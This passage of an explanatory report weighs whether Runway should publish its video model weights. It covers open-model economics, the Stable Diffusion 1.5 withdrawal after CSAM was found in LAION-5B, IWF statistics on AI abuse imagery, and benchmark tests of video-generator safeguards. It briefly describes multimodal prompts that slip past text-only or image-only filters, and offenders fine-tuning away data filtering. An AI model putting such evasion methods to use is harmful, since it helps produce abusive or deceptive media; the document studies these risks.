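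Keirsey would disagree with many of the YouTubers who are suing Runway. He thinks making developers pay for training data would endanger open models and mostly enrich large companies that own rights. When Adobe paid bonuses to the people whose pictures trained its Firefly generator, he writes, the average creator got about $25 to $50. But a creator who objects to Runway's use of their videos would feel little better if Runway released the resulting model openly.

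The lock-in argument is weaker for people who only type prompts. In autumn 2026 they could choose among at least seven video models of about equal quality, priced from under $3 to over $34 a minute, and switch between them in an afternoon. The argument is stronger for a studio like Lionsgate, which can't move a custom model from Runway's computers to a competitor's.

Users of open weights aren't fully independent, either. They need suitable hardware and someone who can keep the software running, and they still depend on a developer for the next version. H3's licence also seriously limits many of the people Keirsey has in mind, because an artist in Los Angeles or London can download the weights but needs MiniMax's permission to use them.

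### Whether open video models can pay

In the first half of 2026, open video models usually gave worse results than closed ones. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked the best open model, LTX-2.3 from the Israeli company Lightricks, 18th out of 23. It was 235 points behind the two leaders, so voters would choose a leader's clip about 80% of the time. Runway's lead over the open models was much smaller. In March, CodeSOTA (2026) gave Gen-4.5 a rating of 1214, against 1179 for Kandinsky 5.0 and 1171 for Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5. At those ratings, voters would prefer Runway's clip to Tencent's only about 56% of the time.

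H3 closed the gap at the top. In late October it was first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which ranks models on turning a still picture into a video with sound:

| Model | Developer | Elo rating | Price per minute | On the firm's open-weight lists in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 1140 | $4.80 | Yes |
| FLUX 3 Max | Black Forest Labs | 1138 | $2.55 | No |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1138 | $34.12 | No |
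| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Google | 1132 | $9.12 | No |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1127 | $12.00 | No |

The margins of error are about 16 points each way, so these five models are effectively tied. The ranking includes no Runway model. 虎嗅's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026) tested H3 against Seedance 2.5 and also found no clear winner. H3's clips looked more cinematic, but Seedance followed camera instructions more exactly.

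However, this success depends heavily on one company. In November's open-weight ranking for text prompts, the best model not based on H3 was LTX-2.5 at 939, 220 points behind. The gap was smaller for silent clips made from a picture, where Nvidia's Cosmos3 was 81 points behind H3. Nvidia can afford to give models away because it sells the chips that run them.

People who doubt that open release works as a business usually cite Stability AI. Mostaque resigned in March 2024 with the company short of money, and new investors rescued it that summer. Stability then began requiring a paid licence from companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue. But its troubles can't all be blamed on giving models away, because it had also spent very heavily on computing. Runway, which kept its models closed, was not profitable in 2025 either.

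Black Forest Labs has done better with a mixture of open and closed models. Its founders Rombach, Blattmann and Esser had all worked on the original latent diffusion research, and Esser had led the work on Gen-1 at Runway. They launched the company in August 2024 with three versions of an image generator called FLUX.1. Anyone could use the fastest version for any purpose. The company published the weights of a second version for non-commercial use and sold access to the best one only through an API. Black Forest Labs' newest video models seem to be closed, since neither FLUX 3 nor FLUX 3 Max appears on the November lists.

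Alibaba has moved further towards closed models. It published the weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2 in 2025, but Wan 2.6 had no open-weight label in June 2026 and Wan 3.0 is missing from the November lists. RCTV reported that Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 was advertised as fully open-source while its weights were still unavailable. Tencent's HunyuanVideo is also missing from the November lists, but they cover only models that produce sound, so its absence doesn't show that Tencent has closed anything. Both companies have other large businesses, so unlike Runway, they don't need a video model to pay for itself.

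Even MiniMax has not released everything. H3 has three parts, and 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026) gives instructions for running only the base model locally. It lists API addresses for the other two, which interpret mixed inputs and raise the resolution to 2K. H3 Max, a version that followed in August, isn't on the open-weight lists either. Runway could do the same by publishing a basic or older Gen model and charging for the newest one and its editing tools. MiniMax began trying this arrangement only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether it is profitable.

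## Does keeping the weights closed reduce misuse?

Reuters listed safety as one of Runway's two reasons for not open-sourcing Gen-2. Runway has not set that argument out in public, but people who favour closed models usually reason like this:

1. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block requests, ban users and fix weaknesses as it finds them.
2. Once a company publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies.
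3. So keeping the weights closed prevents some harm that publishing them would allow.

Keeping the weights closed reduces misuse only if people who want to cause harm would struggle to find an equally good model elsewhere. For video, that was probably true in 2023 and is much more doubtful in late 2026.

### The attempt to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway has itself tried to withdraw an open model, after events that began with a study of the training data. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion captioned web images, parts of which Stability had used to train Stable Diffusion. David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, used LAION's own safety scores to pick out the entries most likely to be unsafe. He then reduced those images to short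 codes and compared them with the codes of known child abuse images. To find uncatalogued images, he searched for images similar to the known ones and used classifiers. Outside organisations then checked the candidates.

According to 404 Media, Thiel found 3,226 suspected images, and the outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one suspected image for every 1.8 million entries on the list. Thiel did not check every entry, so there may have been more. LAION took its datasets offline.

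Stability trained Stable Diffusion on only part of the list, so it is unclear how many of these images the model learned from. It may be able to produce similar images even if it learned from none of them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, explains in *Harm without limits* (2026) that a model that has learned to depict children and sexual activity separately can combine the two unless something prevents it.

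Keeping the weights closed would not have avoided this problem. Runway almost certainly built Gen-1 on Stable Diffusion, so Gen-1 probably inherited some of what that model had learned from LAION. Thiel also could not have audited Runway's internal datasets as he did LAION's public list.

In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned list, having removed more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images. Thiel praised the work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway had removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before, on 29 August. It called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained" and did not mention safety.

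The timing suggests outside pressure played a part. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway only days before the removal why the model was still available. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), written by AI safety experts who had been questioning the companies, treated the removal as an apparent response to those questions. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down. Runway may have planned the removal anyway, since its statement also covered other models and code. But if safety was the reason, Runway had a motive not to say so, because people would have asked why it waited eight months after Thiel's study.

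The public was still using version 1.5, although Runway may well have stopped maintaining it. People and programs had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month, more than any other image generator on the site.

The model was still easy to find after Runway removed it. Civitai, another site for sharing models, still offered version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. On Hugging Face, a community account had put up a copy by 7 September, nine days after the removal. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page has since shown 2.36 million downloads for that copy and another 476,000 for a companion model that fills in missing parts of pictures. If the copy's count covers the last 30 days, as Hugging Face's counts normally do, it was getting about 60 per cent fewer downloads a month than the original had just before its removal. Newer models may explain some of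 the difference, and people who had saved the file did not need to download it again.

Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users organised to save the files before the deadline and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A developer or website can make a released model a little harder to find, but can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

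### Which models offenders use

The best evidence comes from the IWF's analysts, who monitor the places where offenders share material. They call open-source systems the "tool of choice" for making AI abuse imagery, because they run on the offender's own computer without moderation. On some dark-web forums, offenders warn one another against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company could keep records and trace users. Some forums ban members who try to use such services.

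So a hosted service can deter offenders even when its filters are imperfect. But these forums attract people who care a lot about anonymity. Careless offenders who use hosted services are less likely to appear there, so the analysts may be underestimating misuse of closed models.

The IWF found 13 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. According to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, developers released several open-source video models in 2025 that immediately became popular with offenders. The IWF suggests that these models may have contributed to the rise. It warns that its counts depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and it does not break the videos down by model.

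The total number of criminal AI images and videos rose much less than the number of videos. The IWF assessed 15,036 items over the two years, about 7,000 in 2024 and 8,029 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2024 items were still pictures. The number of stills therefore fell by about a third in 2025 while videos multiplied, which fits the analysts' impression that offenders were moving from pictures to video. Of the AI videos, 65 per cent fell into the most serious legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the criminal videos made without AI.

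The number of still images has since risen again. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. That count excludes video and doesn't separate images made with open models from those made with closed ones, so it can't show which kind of model caused the increase.

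Open weights also enable misuse by people who would never install a model themselves. In December 2023 the analytics firm Graphika found dozens of "undressing" websites, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. IEEE Spectrum reports that many of these sites used open image generators, probably including Stable Diffusion. Their customers use a hosted service whose owner does not want to moderate it. Runway can refuse such requests on its own website, but if it published its weights, it could not stop others from building websites that accept them.

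### How well hosted services block misuse

When Runway launched Gen-2 in March 2023, it used software and human moderators to block pornography, violence and copyright infringement. Gulf News' *Generate videos with nothing but words with Gen-2* pointed out that such methods aren't foolproof. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, called a couple of Gen-2's clips "super cool" but thought misuse was only a matter of time: "People are going to try to do bad things with this." He was talking about the technology in general and did not discuss whether Runway should publish the weights.

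In *Building new worlds responsibly*, Runway now describes a longer series of safeguards. It filters its training data, trains its models to avoid some kinds of harmful output and tries to make them fail before launch. Classifiers check what users submit and what the model produces. The system automatically suspends accounts that repeatedly fail these checks, and staff review reports and appeals.

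Runway's usage policy, last updated on 6 March (Runway, 2026), is fairly strict. It forbids nudity, gore, impersonation and the use of anyone's image, video or voice without permission. Runway reports any child abuse material it becomes aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, and indefinitely suspends the accounts involved.

Runway also marks its videos using C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of where a file came from. This helps a newsroom that receives the original file. It helps less against someone determined to deceive people, who can remove the record or film the video off a screen.

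If Runway published its weights, people could run the model without sending requests to Runway, so its classifiers, suspensions and human reviewers would not apply to them. The data filtering and the training against harmful output would still shape the model, but a person with the weights could reverse that training by fine-tuning.

Runway's description gives no figures for blocked requests or suspended accounts, so outside tests matter. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that included Runway. It used 392 pairs of a starting picture and a text prompt, covering ten kinds of harm. In many pairs, the picture and the prompt each looked harmless alone. For example, a photograph of two rival presidential candidates and an instruction to make two people hug are both innocent, but together they produce a fake political video. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored how unsafe each video was,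 based on frames taken from it, and another model scored how well the video matched the prompt.

| Model | Weights | Average unsafety | Average quality | Unsafety on sexual content | Quality on sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | Closed | 17.1 | 46.9 | 19.0 | 68.0 |
| Kling 1.0 | Closed | 24.7 | 59.8 | 42.0 | 73.3 |
| I2VGen-XL | Open | 31.0 | 50.1 | 45.2 | 48.9 |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2 | Open | 33.6 | 63.2 | 51.3 | 75.7 |
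| CogVideoX | Open | 44.5 | 66.8 | 34.3 | 80.4 |

Runway's average unsafety score was less than half that of the three open models taken together. But its quality score was also the lowest, and a model that fails to follow an unsafe request will look safe. On misinformation, Runway scored 1.0 for unsafety and 27.7 for quality, so its videos may not have shown what the prompts asked for. Its result on sexual content is more convincing, because it followed those prompts about as well as most of the other models and still had the lowest unsafety score.

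Kling is also a closed service with filters, yet it did worse than the open CogVideoX on sexual content. The test compared different models, so it can't isolate the effect of hosting. That would require running the same model with and without a company's safeguards. Both closed models were also several versions old by the time the study appeared.

Ma and colleagues also tested filters that examine only the text or only the picture. These failed about 80 per cent of the time in seven of the ten categories. A service that accepts pictures therefore needs to check the text and picture together or check the finished video. Runway says it checks its outputs.

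Tests of other companies' services show that moderation varies widely. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, gave 50 hateful or extremist prompts to four hosted video generators between August and October 2025. *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports that OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Google's Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra refused two and the original Sora refused none. The ADL did not test Runway.

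OpenAI's improvement supports the claim that a company can correct a hosted model, though keeping the weights closed doesn't guarantee that it will. The ADL had sent OpenAI some of its prompts after testing Sora earlier in 2025, and Sora 2 refused several of them. But OpenAI was still offering the original Sora at the time, so users could go back to the version that refused nothing.

Other studies from 2025 had similar results. *VMDT* found that none of the open video generators it tested had a way to refuse or filter requests, while Amazon's closed Nova Reel had better but still limited safeguards. In *AssurAI*, a Korean safety test, Google's Veo 2 rarely produced extremely unsafe videos but did worse on prompts that involved role-play or step-by-step reasoning. The test judged each video by a single frame, so it could have missed harm that depended on movement.

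Valenzuela has not presented Runway's control over its models as the answer to deepfakes. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Masters of Scale, Bob Safian asked him whether preventing deepfakes and scams was Runway's job. Valenzuela compared AI to cars, which society made safer with seat belts and driving licences, and said that responsibility lay less with any one company than with "society as a whole". Runway does moderate its service, but if misuse had been the main reason for keeping the weights closed, his answer would have been an obvious place to say so.

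### Whether closing one model makes a difference

Moderation protects people only if the user Runway turns away can't do the same thing elsewhere. This is the main weakness of the safety argument, and Stable Diffusion is the classic example. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, counted ten precautions OpenAI took, from filtering the training data to banning suspicious users, and knew of no clear case of anyone using the model to make particularly offensive pictures. Less than five months after the announcement, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, which was about as good. OpenAI's precautions still protected its own service, but they did little for a woman whose harasser used Stable Diffusion.

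MiniMax's H3 video model is now about as good as the best closed models, so someone Runway bans for misuse can download H3 instead. Publishing Gen-4.5's weights today would probably add little to what that person can already do.

Casper and colleagues accepted that somebody would have built an open image generator eventually, but argued that delay is valuable in itself because it gives lawmakers and safety researchers time to catch up. The timing of British law supports their argument. The government announced an offence of making or possessing AI tools designed to generate child abuse images only in February 2025, two and a half years after Stable Diffusion came out. If the model had come out later, offenders would have had less time to use it before the law changed.

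Each further release can also make abusive videos easier to produce or more realistic, even when similar models exist. A new model may run on a smaller graphics card or be easier to fine-tune. Nobody seems to have measured how much abuse any particular video model's release added, so the size of this effect is a matter of judgement. The jump in the IWF's count from 13 videos to 3,443 suggests that the first good open video models mattered a lot, but it is much weaker evidence about later ones.

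By this reasoning, the safety case for keeping Gen-2 closed was strongest in 2023, when Runway made the decision. Offenders seem to have had few usable video tools even in 2024. Gen-2's clips were short, blurry and shaky, but outsiders would have worked on an open version as they had on Stable Diffusion, and some would have adapted it for abuse. Keeping it closed may have delayed abusive AI video by a year or more, though other developers might have supplied video tools sooner if there had been demand for them.

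Casper and colleagues thought that publishing how a model works can undo the benefit of restricting access to it, so they would probably have objected to Runway publishing Gen-1's method, even though it kept the weights closed. Rebuilding the model from the paper would have been much harder than downloading the weights, though.

By the same reasoning, Runway's release of version 1.5 looks less reckless. Version 1.4 was already public and was trained on data from the same source, so version 1.5 only improved on a model offenders already had. But small improvements can matter when a whole community settles on one version. More than a year later, Thiel called version 1.5 "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery".

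### Filtering the data before an open release

A developer can also publish a model that was never trained on the most dangerous material. Stability tried this when it removed explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology* (Meyer, 2022) reports that Mostaque told users the company had to stop the model from making either pictures of children or pornography, because allowing both was a recipe for disaster. Stability chose to block pornography, and some users accused it of censorship.

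Filtering the training data makes abuse harder but doesn't prevent it. It works better than a filter in the accompanying code, which users can delete in a minute. To restore what Stability left out, someone has to collect suitable images and fine-tune the model on them. Determined offenders do this, and the Internet Watch Foundation has found them exchanging both datasets and fine-tuned models.

Stability's larger problem was that it filtered too late. People who disliked version 2.0 could stay with version 1.5, and Thiel found that many did. If Stability and its partners had filtered the data before the first release in August 2022, users would have had no unfiltered version to go back to. Runway would face the same problem if it published a carefully filtered video model now, since offenders could use the open models already available. For the same reason, though, the release would do little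 harm.

Filtering the training data also works much better against sexual abuse than against deception. Most film-makers can use a video model that wasn't trained on pornography, but they need one that can show how ordinary people look and move. That same ability is enough to show two politicians hugging when they never met, and no filter could remove it without ruining the model. A hosted service can check requests and outputs for deceptive video, which gives it an advantage that an open model can't match.

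Developers can't lawfully check whether the filtering has worked by trying to make child abuse images themselves. The British government has moved to let designated bodies such as the IWF run these tests, but the IWF notes that companies have no legal duty to test their models before release. Runway could act on a bad result at any time if it hosted the model, but it would need the result before release if it planned to publish the weights.
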